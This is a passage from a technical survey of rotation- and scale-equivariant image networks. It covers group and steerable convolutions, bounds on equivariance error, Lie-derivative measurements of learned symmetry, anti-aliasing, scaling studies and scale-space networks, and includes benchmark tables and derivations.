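| $C_6$ | multiples of 60° | 0.89% |
| $C_8$ | multiples of 45° | 0.84% |
| $C_{12}$ | multiples of 30° | 0.80% |
| $C_{16}$ | multiples of 22.5° | 0.82% |
| $C_{20}$ | multiples of 18° | 0.83% |
| SO(2), length-only nonlinearity | all | 1.38% |
| SO(2), best gated version | all | 1.01% |

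Most of the improvement comes from the first four orientations. Going from four to eight reduces the error by another 0.18 points, and Weiler and Cesa find that the gains level off at 8 to 12 orientations. The remaining differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. One likely reason is that small filters on a pixel grid can't distinguish much finer angles. Another is that the training digits already appear at all angles, so the network can learn to handle angles between its built-in orientations.

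The SO(2) networks guarantee equivariance to more rotations than the $C_N$ networks but make more errors. The nonlinearity seems to explain much of the difference in error. Replacing the length-only nonlinearity with a gated one, with no other changes, reduced the error from 1.38% to 1.09%. Franzen and Wand's later success with ReLU also suggests this. Weiler and Cesa also rebuilt the original Harmonic Networks design, which uses complex numbers and allows fewer filters, and its error was between 1.47% and 1.61%.

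Extending the guarantee to mirror images raised the 16-rotation network's error from 0.82% to 1.65%, because a mirror-invariant network can't distinguish a digit from a different digit that resembles its mirror image. The same design had almost the same error, 1.62%, when trained and tested on digits that were both rotated and mirrored, as expected of a network that treats an image and its mirror image alike.

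In a separate test of larger networks, one with 16 rotations had an error of 0.72%, compared with 1.69% for the original Harmonic Networks. A version with mirror symmetry in all but its last layers reached 0.68%.

As with group convolutions, the amount of computation a trained network needs depends on its number of channels. The weights are fixed after training, so the program computes each steerable filter once and then runs a standard convolution.

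### Bounds on the equivariance error

Since the implementation is only approximate at most angles, several papers have derived upper limits on its error. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* gives one for a single layer. For a rotation $R$ and shift $t$, the error is at most

$$C\big(\Delta(t,R)+\Delta(R)+n_a^{-\alpha}\big)\sum_{y}\lVert f(y)\rVert.$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the interpolation defects of the whole movement and of the rotation alone. $n_a$ is the number of angles sampled on each ring, and $\alpha$ describes the smoothness of the interpolation rule. With linear interpolation, $\alpha=1$, so doubling the number of angles halves the last term. With the nearest-pixel rule, $\alpha=0$, so adding angles doesn't reduce the term. The theorem requires an upper limit on the network's weights but doesn't require the image to be smooth.

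For a quarter turn, the $\Delta$ terms vanish but the term with $n_a$ remains, so this formula doesn't reproduce the exact guarantee. A separate result in the paper does, by showing that the sampled filter satisfies the kernel constraint exactly if the turn maps the pixels and the sampled angles onto themselves. For quarter turns, this requires $n_a$ to be a multiple of four.

Researchers in image restoration, which removes noise, blur or rain from pictures, have studied whole networks. The first analysis for networks of any depth came from *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023). Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation Equivariant Arbitrary-scale Image Super-Resolution*, extended this work to a network that enlarges photographs by any chosen factor. For a network with $t$ orientations and any angle of rotation, they bound the error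 by

$$C\delta+\frac{\hat C}{t},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between pixels. At the $t$ built-in angles the second term disappears. With two or four orientations, the error at those angles is exactly zero, in agreement with the proof for group convolutions. The theorem covers convolutions and ReLU followed by the enlarging stage. A subsampling layer would still have to meet the condition on image width.

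Xie and colleagues assume that the image consists of samples from a smooth function with upper limits on its values, slope and curvature. The filters must satisfy similar limits and fall to zero at the edge of their window. Small changes in the input to the network's final stage must produce only limited changes in its output. Moderate limits can be enough for a blurred photograph, but a sharp edge, where the brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, requires very large limits on slope and curvature.

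Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, make similar assumptions but let the network learn which symmetry to respect. The rim of a cup looks like an ellipse from the side, so two parts of it match only after a rotation combined with stretching. The network learns three parameters $w$ that describe the stretching. The error of its first layer is at most

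$$\tilde C\lVert w-\hat w\rVert+Ch^2,$$

where $\hat w$ stands for the parameters that suit the dataset best and $h$ is again the pixel spacing. Finer pixels therefore remove the error only if training finds the right parameters, and the paper states that nothing guarantees this.

In *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, Tan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask instead how equivariant the best possible restoration method would be. They treat a dataset as symmetric if a chosen measure of image features, averaged over all its images, hardly changes when the images are rotated. The ideal method's equivariance error depends on the pixel spacing and on how far the dataset falls short of this symmetry. The proof assumes smooth images. To apply the result to real networks, they also assume that a well-trained network approaches the ideal method. The theorem gives a reason to build in symmetry,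 but it doesn't limit the equivariance error of any particular network.

### Can these bounds certify a prediction?

If a rotation can change each class score by at most $\varepsilon$, it cannot change the label when the network's margin, the highest score's lead over the second highest, is more than $2\varepsilon$. A bound this small relative to the margin certifies the label. The restoration networks output images rather than class scores, but we can still ask whether bounds of this kind are small enough to be useful.

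Take the single-layer bound from the image-translation paper and suppose that training has found exactly the right symmetry, so that only $Ch^2$ remains. The constant $C$ includes the term $8F_1H_2p^2$, where $F_1$ is the limit on brightness, $H_2$ the limit on the filter's curvature and $p$ the filter's width in pixels. Let $M$ be the filter's largest value. The theorem requires the filter to fall from $M$ to zero within a distance of $(p+1)h/2$. A smooth function can do this only if its curvature reaches at least $8M/\big((p+1)^2h^2\big)$ somewhere. The pixel spacing then cancels:

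$$Ch^2\;\ge\;\frac{64\,p^2}{(p+1)^2}\,F_1M.$$

For a 3 × 3 filter, the right-hand side is $36F_1M$. Such a filter adds up nine products, none larger in magnitude than $F_1M$, so any two of its outputs differ by at most $18F_1M$, whether or not the filter is steerable. The bound is therefore at least twice this trivial limit. For a 5 × 5 filter, the bound is at least $44F_1M$ and the trivial limit is $50F_1M$.

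Increasing the image resolution doesn't reduce the error if the filters stay three pixels wide. The error shrinks with $h^2$ only if each filter keeps covering the same area of the scene, and so spans more pixels as the resolution increases.

Depth makes the problem much worse. The constant that Xie and colleagues derive for a whole network contains the product

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} n_{l-1}\,p^2F_l,$$

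with one factor for each of the $L$ layers. Here $n_{l-1}$ is the number of channels entering layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the limit on its filter values. They point out that this product is finite, which is enough to show that the error vanishes as the pixels become finer. It is not enough for a certificate. With 64 channels, 3 × 3 filters and no filter value above 0.05, each factor is 28.8, and seven layers give about 16 billion. The product is so large because it assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as its largest weight would allow, with no cancellation between positive and negative weights.

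The term for angles between the built-in orientations is smaller but still far too large. Its constant is

$$\hat C=4\pi\,n_L\,G\,\big(\text{image width}+L(p+1)\big)$$

for a square image, where $n_L$ is the number of channels leaving the last convolution and $G$ limits how strongly the final stage responds to a change in its input. For a digit 28 pixels wide and the same seven layers, $\hat C$ is about $45{,}000\,G$. Sixteen orientations reduce the term to about $2{,}800\,G$, whereas on the benchmark accuracy had stopped improving by then.

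The bounds explain why finer sampling and more orientations should help, but their constants are too large to guarantee that a label stays the same after a 45-degree rotation. Under quarter turns, the whole-network bound is zero for every image, but we already knew this without assuming smoothness, because quarter turns only rearrange the pixels.

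## Measuring the equivariance of trained networks

The theoretical error bounds are too large to be useful for a trained network, but researchers can measure the error instead. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, developed a measure based on very small movements of the image and applied it to 410 image classifiers. Some were convolutional networks, and others were vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Transformers have no built-in shift symmetry, yet after training they were often at least as equivariant as convolutional networks.

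### The Lie derivative

Turn an image by a small angle $t$, run the network, and turn the output back. If the network is equivariant, the result is the same for every $t$. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it starts to change:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}(T'_t)^{-1}f(T_t x).$$

For a classifier, $T'_t$ is the identity, so the Lie derivative is the rate at which the class probabilities change as the image begins to rotate. The definition also works for shifts and other continuous movements.

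Suppose a pair of steerable filter responses is (3, 4) and should turn with the image. If we rotate the image by $t$ and then turn the pair back, we get (3, 4) for every $t$, so the derivative is zero. If we wrongly expected the pair to stay constant, we would not turn it back, and the derivative would be $(-4, 3)$, an apparent error of length 5. We therefore need the correct $T'_t$ to measure the error accurately.

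Gruver and colleagues reduce the derivative to a single number, the local equivariance error, by squaring its length, dividing by the number of outputs and averaging over images. To compute the derivative, they move the image by bilinear interpolation and use automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes gradients in training. This avoids having to choose a test angle.

If the Lie derivative is zero for every image, the network is equivariant to rotations of any size. Turning by $\theta+t$ is the same as turning by $\theta$ and then by $t$, so the rate of change at angle $\theta$ is the Lie derivative of the image $T_\theta x$, which is also zero. This argument assumes that rotations compose exactly, but resampled rotations do so only approximately. It also doesn't cover mirror images, because no series of small movements can produce one. A p4 network can be exactly invariant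 to quarter turns and still have a large Lie derivative, because its output may change at the angles in between.

### Which layers cause the error

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. If layer $h$ comes before layer $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal{L}f)(h(x))+df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where the matrix $df$ describes how $f$ amplifies or damps small changes in its input. The first term is the error that $f$ adds, and the second is the error from $h$ after it has passed through $f$. Repeating the step gives one term for each layer.

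If the first of two layers has an error of 0.1, which the second triples to 0.3, and the second adds an error of −0.2, the total is 0.1. Gruver and colleagues plot the size of each contribution, here 0.3 and 0.2, so their plots don't show when errors cancel. Repairing the layer with the largest contribution would therefore not necessarily reduce the total.

In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from subsampling and nonlinearities. In transformers, the first step, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, contributed the most, and the other nonlinear layers contributed about equally to the rest. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the breakdown was almost the same for rotation and rescaling as for shifts, although convolution is designed only for shifts. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause of all these errors.

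### Aliasing and the half-pixel shift

Take a row of eight pixels that holds three cycles of a wave:

$$1,\; -0.71,\; 0,\; 0.71,\; -1,\; 0.71,\; 0,\; -0.71.$$

Keeping every second pixel of the three-cycle wave leaves 1, 0, −1, 0, which looks like a single cycle because four samples can't represent three cycles. If the original wave shifts half a pixel to the right, the four samples become 0.38, −0.92, −0.38, 0.92. A true one-cycle wave shifted the same way would give 0.92, 0.38, −0.92, −0.38. The false wave has moved 1.5 pixels to the left.

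The paper's theorem gives the size of this error. Let $H_n$ be the strength of the wave with $n$ cycles and $\text{Alias}(n)$ the number of cycles it appears to have after subsampling. For one-dimensional movement at speed $v$, the squared length of the Lie derivative is

$$(2\pi)^2v^2\sum_n |H_n|^2\big(\text{Alias}(n)-n\big)^2.$$

Waves that the coarser grid can represent keep their frequency and add nothing to the equivariance error. In the example, $\text{Alias}(3)=-1$, and the minus sign means that the wave moves the wrong way. The frequencies 3 and -1 differ by 4, and the false wave ended up 2 pixels from where it should be, which is four times the shift.

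The published two-dimensional formula adds a matching term for vertical movement but omits a cross term between the two directions. As a result, it gives a positive value for fine diagonal stripes moving along their own length, even though the stripes don't change and the error is zero.

Nonlinearities also cause aliasing along a row of pixels, as they do in the response curves of steerable networks. Suppose the row holds the wave 0, 1, 0, −1. Setting the negative value to zero gives an average of 0.25, but shifting the wave by half a pixel first raises the average to 0.35. A whole-pixel shift only reorders the values, so the average stays at 0.25.

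Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss much of a network's equivariance error, and camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. A nonlinearity acts on each pixel separately, so it commutes exactly with any whole-pixel shift. Subsampling by two also passes such a test if the shift is an even number of pixels.

### Removing the aliasing

The remedy for subsampling is to blur the feature map first, which removes the detail that the coarser grid can't represent. Zhang's BlurPool layer (2019) does this. For nonlinearities, Karras and colleagues (2021) computed extra samples between the pixels, applied the nonlinearity on the finer grid, and filtered the result before returning to the original grid.

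*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applies both ideas to XCiT, a vision transformer whose attention weights come from sums over all positions and so don't change when the image shifts. It compares the modified network with the original XCiT and with a version whose subsampling grid depends on the image content. All the shifts in the table wrap around, so pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other.

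| Network | Accuracy | Same answer, random whole-pixel shift | Same answer, random half-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Content-based grid | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Anti-aliased | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The content-based grid handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly but not half-pixel ones. Anti-aliasing handles both almost perfectly, but training takes seven times as long, mainly because its filters use Fourier transforms that run slowly on graphics processors.

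### What training and size contribute

Among the 410 models, those with a lower equivariance error for shifts tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy. More accurate models were also more equivariant to rotation and shearing. Two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends.

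BlurPool reduced the equivariance error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training could reduce it more. One of the better training recipes relied heavily on blending pairs of images and pasting pieces of one image into another, techniques that have no obvious connection to symmetry.

Confidence may explain part of the link with accuracy. The measure uses class probabilities, and with two classes a probability $p$ changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate of the underlying score difference. That factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A more confident network therefore gets a smaller error even if its scores change just as much when the image moves.

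Training can also produce rotation invariance when the data include rotated images. Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pre-trained on photographs and trained it further on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Its error was 1.14%, about half the 2.28% of Cohen and Welling's p4 network, though the best steerable network reached 0.68%. In *Implicit Equivariance in Convolutional Networks*, Khetan, Arora and colleagues (2021) instead penalised equivariance error directly during training. Their network was about as accurate on rotated digits as a steerable one, but its mean squared equivariance error was around $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-12}$ for the steerable network.

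Later work supports the claim that ordinary networks learn symmetry from data, but it also narrows what can be concluded from the Lie derivative. Schlesinger and colleagues trained ordinary networks with and without rotated copies of the training images. By the researchers' similarity score, adding the copies made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks, but not for colouring black-and-white photographs, perhaps because colouring depends more on texture than on position.

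They also found that the Lie derivative can rank networks in the wrong order. On sets of points in the plane, a provably equivariant network got the worst error, 0.9999, and an untrained one got the best, 0.2518. The measure used the wrong output action for the equivariant network, as in the (3, 4) example, and the untrained network scored well because its features hardly responded to the input. The wrong-action problem affects hidden layers, particularly in steerable networks. It doesn't affect the comparison of the 410 classifiers, because class probabilities should stay constant when the image is transformed.

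The similarity score can be computed without assuming how the group acts on the output, but it misses aliasing. In one test, subsampling without a filter raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, and the score did not detect the increase. Filtering before subsampling brought the error down to 0.153.

Michaeli and Soudry's tests qualify the comparison between architectures. When they moved the cropping window by up to six pixels and counted the worst result, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any of the five other models compared, including the three versions of XCiT. Under shifts of up to one pixel, it did better than the transformers with convolutional or hierarchical designs. It was at least three times as large as those networks, so the difference may not come from architecture alone.

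### Why a small average is not a certificate

If rotations compose, the total change in a classifier's output is the sum of the small changes along the way:

$$f(T_\theta x)-f(x)=\int_0^\theta \mathcal{L}f(T_s x)\,ds.$$

A certificate would require a limit on how fast the class probabilities change over the whole range of rotations. Suppose we could prove that, for one image, no class probability changes faster than 0.2 per radian between 0 and 30 degrees (0.52 radians). Then no probability could change by more than 0.105, and the label would be safe if the top class led by more than 0.21 at 0 degrees. The local equivariance error provides no such limit, because it uses the derivative only at the starting angle and averages over a sample of images. A network whose answer flips abruptly at 7 degrees can have a derivative of zero at 0 degrees.

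The table above shows how far an average can be from the worst case. A random whole-pixel shift left 91.4% of the original network's answers unchanged. When Michaeli and Soudry tried all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the network was right on every shift, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%.

Large movements can also cause errors that small ones don't reveal. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, with a simple classifier on top that labels each part of a photograph. The labels' overlap with the correct regions, scored out of 1, was 0.762 on upright images and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift. It was 0.456 after a quarter turn, even though the test turned the features back before labelling them.

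Measured equivariance also depends on the images used for the test. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on unfamiliar kinds of image, including tissue slides and photographs of the retina. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. An average measured on everyday photographs may therefore overstate how equivariant a network will be on a pathology laboratory's images.

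### Built-in symmetry with more data and computation

If large networks can learn most of a symmetry, building it in may not be worth the effort. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a trend towards relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry, especially in models of molecules, and calls for more side-by-side comparisons. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, is a prominent example of a model without built-in symmetry.

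The most systematic comparisons come from outside image classification. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained ordinary and equivariant transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. With little data, the equivariant version was far better, but training the ordinary version on rotated and reflected copies of the data closed this gap if the training repeated the data often enough. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant version had about half the error of the ordinary one at every computing budget, up to $10^{19}$ operations. These budgets count theoretical operations, and actual training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten.

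Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariance grows with scale when networks predict the forces between atoms. The error fell in proportion to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. Without built-in rotation symmetry, $\gamma$ was 0.14, and in the most elaborate equivariant network it was 0.40. Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 28% in the first case and 60% in the second. Training on rotated copies didn't change the exponent. But the networks differed in other ways, such as how many atoms they process together in each step, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference.

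Neither scaling up nor data augmentation makes a learned symmetry exact. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), training on the whole group closed the gap in task performance but did not produce exact equivariance. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that an ordinary network trained with augmentation matched a network with an invariant output only when it also averaged its predictions over the orbit of each input at test time, and that average is itself exactly invariant.

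Built-in symmetry can now reduce the computation an image network needs. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) describes mirror-equivariant networks for ImageNet with about half the usual parameters and operations. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to quarter turns. Its layers store features in groups of eight numbers, one for each turned or mirrored version. An ordinary layer needs 64 multiplications to convert one such group into another. The eight numbers can also be rewritten as four numbers that at most change sign under the transformations and two pairs that transform like the coordinates of an arrow. An equivariant layer can't mix components that transform differently, so it needs only 12 multiplications.

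One large vision transformer used equivariant layers in its first half and invariant features after that. It needed 62% as many operations as the ordinary version and classified 84.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.6% for the ordinary version. Randomly rotating the photographs lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points but did not lower the invariant network's. A third version, which dropped the symmetry halfway through, reached 85.0% on upright photographs but lost 13.4 points on rotated ones. On images of white blood cells, which have no natural upright position, a smaller invariant network did better than its ordinary counterpart on most measures.

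## Shrinking images: scale-equivariant networks

An object looks smaller in a photograph when the camera is further away, but its label stays the same. Shrinking an image loses more information than rotating it, since halving the width and height leaves only a quarter of the pixel values. Worrall and Welling (2019) designed convolutional networks to account for this loss of information in *Deep Scale-spaces*.

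### Why shrinking has no inverse

Many large images shrink to the same small one, so software that enlarges the small image has to guess the missing detail. Shrinking therefore fails the inverse condition for a group. It still meets two of the other group conditions, closure (halving twice is quartering) and associativity, which are the two that define a semigroup. Worrall and Welling consider only shrinking because enlarging a pixel image has no single correct result.

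The missing inverse limits what we can ask of a classifier. Under a group, two images either share an orbit or have orbits that never meet. Under shrinking, two different images $x$ and $y$ can end up as the same small image, $Sx = Sy$. An exactly invariant classifier would then have to give them the same answer:

$$f(x) = f(Sx) = f(Sy) = f(y).$$

If an image is shrunk to a single pixel that holds its average brightness, the answer of an exactly scale-invariant classifier can depend only on that average. Rahman and Yeh (2023) conclude from this in *Truly Scale-Equivariant Deep Nets with Fourier Layers* that exact scale invariance is undesirable in a classifier. Equivariant layers don't have this problem, because their output can shrink along with the input.

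### Blur, then subsample

The simplest way to halve an image is to keep every second pixel in each direction. This composes perfectly, since doing it twice keeps every fourth pixel, but it causes aliasing unless the program blurs the image first. The blur must also allow the combined steps to compose.

Worrall and Welling use a Gaussian blur, whose width is given by its variance. On a continuous plane, two Gaussian blurs in a row equal a single one whose variance is the sum of the two. They assume that every image already contains a blur of variance $s_0 = 1/4$, measured in pixels, which they call the zero-scale. Shrinking by a factor $a$ (1/2 for halving) multiplies all lengths by $a$ and therefore all variances by $a^2$. For the small image to have the zero-scale blur again, the added variance $t$ must satisfy $a^2(t+s_0)=s_0$, so

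$$t(a) = \frac{s_0}{a^2}-s_0.$$

Halving needs an added variance of $0.25\times 4-0.25=0.75$, and quartering needs $0.25\times 16-0.25=3.75$. Halving twice should give the same result as quartering. The second blur acts on pixels that are twice as far apart, so in the original pixels its variance is $4\times 0.75=3$. Together the two blurs have a variance of $0.75+3=3.75$, as required. The same holds for any two factors $a$ and $b$:

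$$t(a)+\frac{t(b)}{a^2}=\frac{s_0}{a^2}-s_0+\frac{s_0}{a^2b^2}-\frac{s_0}{a^2}=t(ab).$$

On a pixel grid, two halvings are only approximately equivalent to one quartering. Worrall and Welling use a discrete version of the Gaussian, whose variances still add up to 3.75, but the two methods produce blurs with different shapes. If a row of pixels contains a single 1, at a position that both methods keep, that pixel holds 0.31 after two halvings and 0.21 after one quartering. The results are much closer for smooth images. A wave 16 pixels long keeps 75.8% of its strength after two halvings and 75.2% after one quartering. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces*, therefore prove the symmetry of the first layer for continuous images and treat the pixel version as a discretisation.

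### A correlation for semigroups

The first layer of a deep scale-space network turns the image into a stack of increasingly blurred copies, called a scale-space. Level $k$ has the blur needed for shrinking by $2^k$ but keeps its full size. Let $f_k(z)$ be its value at pixel $z$. If we halve the input, the new stack is

$$f'_k(z)=f_{k+1}(2z).$$

Each level of the new stack is therefore the next level of the old one, sampled at every second pixel. Shrinking the image moves its content along the scale axis, much as a quarter turn moves it from one orientation channel to the next.

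The layers that follow use an operation that works for any semigroup. Let $L_s$ be the rule that applies the transformation $s$ to an image, with $L_sL_t=L_{st}$. The semigroup correlation of a filter $\psi$ with an image $f$ is

$$[\psi\star f](s)=\sum_x \psi(x)\,L_s[f](x).$$

If we first transform the image by $t$, we get

$$\sum_x\psi(x)\,L_s[L_t[f]](x)=\sum_x\psi(x)\,L_{st}[f](x)=[\psi\star f](st).$$

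The transformed image's response at $s$ therefore equals the original image's response at $st$. The proof uses only the composition rule, not inverses.

The group convolutions of Cohen and Welling rotate the filter and keep the image fixed. Rotating the image instead would be equivalent, because turning the image one way gives the same sum of products as turning the filter the other way. Shrinking has no such equivalence, because no enlargement exactly reverses it. Worrall and Welling point out that a similar formula with the transformation applied to the filter is not equivariant, so the network has to transform the image instead.

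On the stack of blurred copies, the correlation becomes

$$[\psi\star f]_k(z)=\sum_{\ell\ge 0}\sum_y\psi_\ell(y)\,f_{k+\ell}(2^ky+z).$$

At level $k$, the filter's weights lie $2^k$ pixels apart. A 3 × 3 filter at level 3 spans 17 pixels but needs only nine multiplications, and the layer reuses the existing blurred copies instead of blurring again. We can check the symmetry by shrinking the input by a factor of two, which replaces $f_{k+\ell}(2^ky+z)$ with $f_{k+\ell+1}(2^{k+1}y+2z)$. The sum is then $[\psi\star f]_{k+1}(2z)$, the original response one level up.

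Setting negative numbers to zero also preserves the symmetry, because shrinking only moves values to new places within the stack. It would not commute with a blur.

### The ends of the scale axis

The orientation channels of a rotation-equivariant network form a circle, so a response that leaves one end of the list returns at the other, but scale levels form a line. Worrall and Welling use four levels, numbered 0 to 3, for shrinking by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Halving the input moves each response down one level, so the original level 0 responses are lost and level 3 receives responses from a level that the network never computed for the original image.

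A maximum over the levels can therefore change when the image is halved. Suppose a feature's strongest responses at levels 0 to 4 are 9, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The network computes the first four for the original image, with a maximum of 9, and the last four for the halved image, with a maximum of 4. If the responses were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, the maximum would rise from 6 to 9.

With more scale levels, the maximum over scales would not rise when the image shrinks, but it could still fall, as Sangalli and colleagues noted in 2021 for an infinite scale axis. In *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022), Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues showed that sums and averages over scales have the same flaw, and described it as intrinsic to the semigroup approach. Pooling over positions adds another error, because an image halved in width and height has responses at only a quarter of the positions.

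Cutting the scale axis short also causes errors in the layers before the pooling. A filter that spans two levels uses level $k+1$ to compute level $k$, so the top level is wrong after one such layer and the top two are wrong after two. To limit these errors, Worrall and Welling used filters that span at most two levels and alternated them with filters that span one. They measured the equivariance error in untrained networks with one to three layers and eight scale levels. The relative error was typically below 0.01 until the filters reached the end of the axis, where it rose sharply. They attribute the small remaining error to cutting off the tails of the Gaussian. The mismatch between two halvings and one quartering probably also contributes.

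### Tissue patches and street scenes

On PatchCamelyon, the scale-equivariant network classified 88.1% of tissue patches correctly, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary network of the same type. The rotation-equivariant network of Veeling and colleagues was more accurate, at 89.8%.

The gains were much larger on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Scores are mean average precision (higher is better).

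| Network | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, same number of parameters | 45.66 |
| Ordinary, same number of channels | 49.99 |
| Scale-equivariant, some filters span two levels | 63.53 |
| Scale-equivariant, all filters span one level | 64.78 |

The best network never combines information from different scales before the final average. Its layers also avoid the errors that spread from the end of the scale axis, which may explain its small lead. Worrall and Welling had to shrink the ordinary networks because their computing resources were limited, so they warn that better results exist in the literature.

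Neither experiment isolates the effect of the symmetry, since objects in the training and test images have the same range of sizes. In their 2021 study, Sangalli and colleagues tested new sizes by training networks on handwritten digits enlarged by a factor of two and testing them on digits at factors from 0.5 to 8. Accuracy peaked at the training size and one level on either side of it (factors 1, 2 and 4), and was lower between these sizes, where the proof doesn't apply.

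In a second test, they trained networks to outline stars and disks of one size, then rescaled each shape separately by a random factor between 1/4 and 4. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area that the two cover together. The network with Gaussian blur scored 0.88, and an ordinary convolutional network scored 0.63. A U-Net, a common design for outlining objects that shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them again, scored 0.70. A version without any blur also scored 0.88, which fits the theory, since plain subsampling composes too. The best version scored 0.93. It replaced the blur with dilation, which expands bright areas, and it preserved the notches of the stars better.

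### Making a U-Net scale-equivariant

A U-Net needs layers that shrink and enlarge its maps, and Worrall and Welling had not analysed how these affect the symmetry. The 2022 paper by Sangalli and colleagues found that ordinary max pooling, applied to each scale level separately, breaks it. Keeping every second position after a scale correlation preserves it, because

$$D[f'](k,z)=f'_k(2z)=f_{k+1}(4z)=D[f](k+1,2z),$$

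where $D$ is the subsampling step.

Equivariance is harder to achieve when a network enlarges its feature maps. Suppose two maps agree on every second pixel and differ elsewhere. Halving them keeps only the matching pixels, so enlarging them afterwards gives identical results. Enlarging them first and then halving them returns the original maps, which differ. No enlarging layer can therefore give the same result in both orders for both maps. Sangalli and colleagues prove that equivariance holds if the maps are themselves enlargements of coarser ones and the shrinking isn't too strong. They acknowledge that real images never meet this condition, though it is a reasonable approximation when the objects are large.

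They trained the network on photographs of cats and dogs at one size and tested it at sizes from a quarter to four times as large. It outlined the animals better than an ordinary U-Net. To make it more robust, they switched off each scale level with a probability of 25% during training. With this addition it beat a U-Net trained on rescaled copies over the whole range of test sizes. On microscope images of cells it again generalised better than the ordinary U-Net, but switching off levels made no significant difference. One pass through the pet photographs took 97 seconds, compared with 24 for the ordinary U-Net.

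### Treating scaling as a group

On a continuous plane, enlarging an image undoes shrinking exactly, so all scalings form a group. Sosnovik and colleagues used this in their scale-equivariant steerable networks (SESN) of 2020, which apply each filter in several sizes. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives the derivation for images. Rescaling an image $h$ by $s$ puts the value $h(u/s)$ at the point $u$. Applying a filter $\psi$ and substituting $w=v/s$ gives

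$$\int h(v/s)\,\psi(v-u)\,dv=s^2\int h(w)\,\psi\big(s(w-u/s)\big)\,dw.$$

Apart from the factor $s^2$, this is the response of the original image at $u/s$ to a filter rescaled by $1/s$. A network with the filter in both sizes can therefore match the two responses.

The substitution fails on a pixel grid because rescaled filters need values between the existing ones. SESN defines its filters on the plane and then samples them. DISCO, a later design by the same group, instead searches for the discrete filters that best preserve the symmetry over a fixed set of scales.

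Rahman and Yeh measured the equivariance error that remains in trained networks from input to final feature map, as the squared error relative to the squared size of the features. On small colour photographs, the error was 0.16 for an ordinary network, 0.04 for SESN, 0.06 for DISCO and 0.02 for the method of Worrall and Welling. On handwritten digits, DISCO's error was 0.44. These figures depend on how one shrinks the image, and Rahman and Yeh used an operation that the earlier networks were not designed for.

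### Exact equivariance to ideal downsampling

Ideal downsampling removes every wave too fine for the smaller grid and leaves the others unchanged. Removing all waves with more than eight cycles and then all those with more than four is the same as removing everything above four at once. So, unlike the discrete Gaussian, ideal downsampling composes exactly on pixels. Ideal downsampling treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined.

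A network is exactly equivariant to ideal downsampling if each output wave with $k$ cycles depends only on input waves with at most $k$ cycles. If an output wave fits on the smaller grid, then so do all the input waves it depends on. Shrinking leaves those input waves unchanged, so the output wave doesn't change either.

Convolution meets the condition because it multiplies each wave by its own factor. Setting negative numbers to zero does not. If we do this to the row 0, 1, 0, −1 and then shrink it to one pixel by taking the average, we get 0.25, but if we shrink the row first, we get 0. To prevent this, Rahman and Yeh compute each output wave separately. They remove all input waves with more cycles than the one they want, set the negatives to zero, and keep only the wanted wave from the result. In the example, both orders then give 0.

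Doing this for every wave takes a lot of computation, so the network guarantees equivariance only for a chosen list of image sizes. For handwritten digits, the list was every width from 8 to 28 pixels. The measured equivariance error was 0.00, and accuracy was 98.89%, compared with 98.56% for DISCO and 97.37% for an ordinary network. When Rahman and Yeh trained only on full-size digits, the error at the smaller sizes was still zero, but DISCO was slightly more accurate, at 99.14% against 98.88%.

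On colour photographs between 48 and 97 pixels wide, the Fourier network reached 73.32% accuracy, and the best competitor reached 58.44%. The comparison favours the Fourier network because it accepts images of different sizes, while most of the others needed a black border around the smaller images. Rahman and Yeh believe that the border lowered those networks' accuracy.

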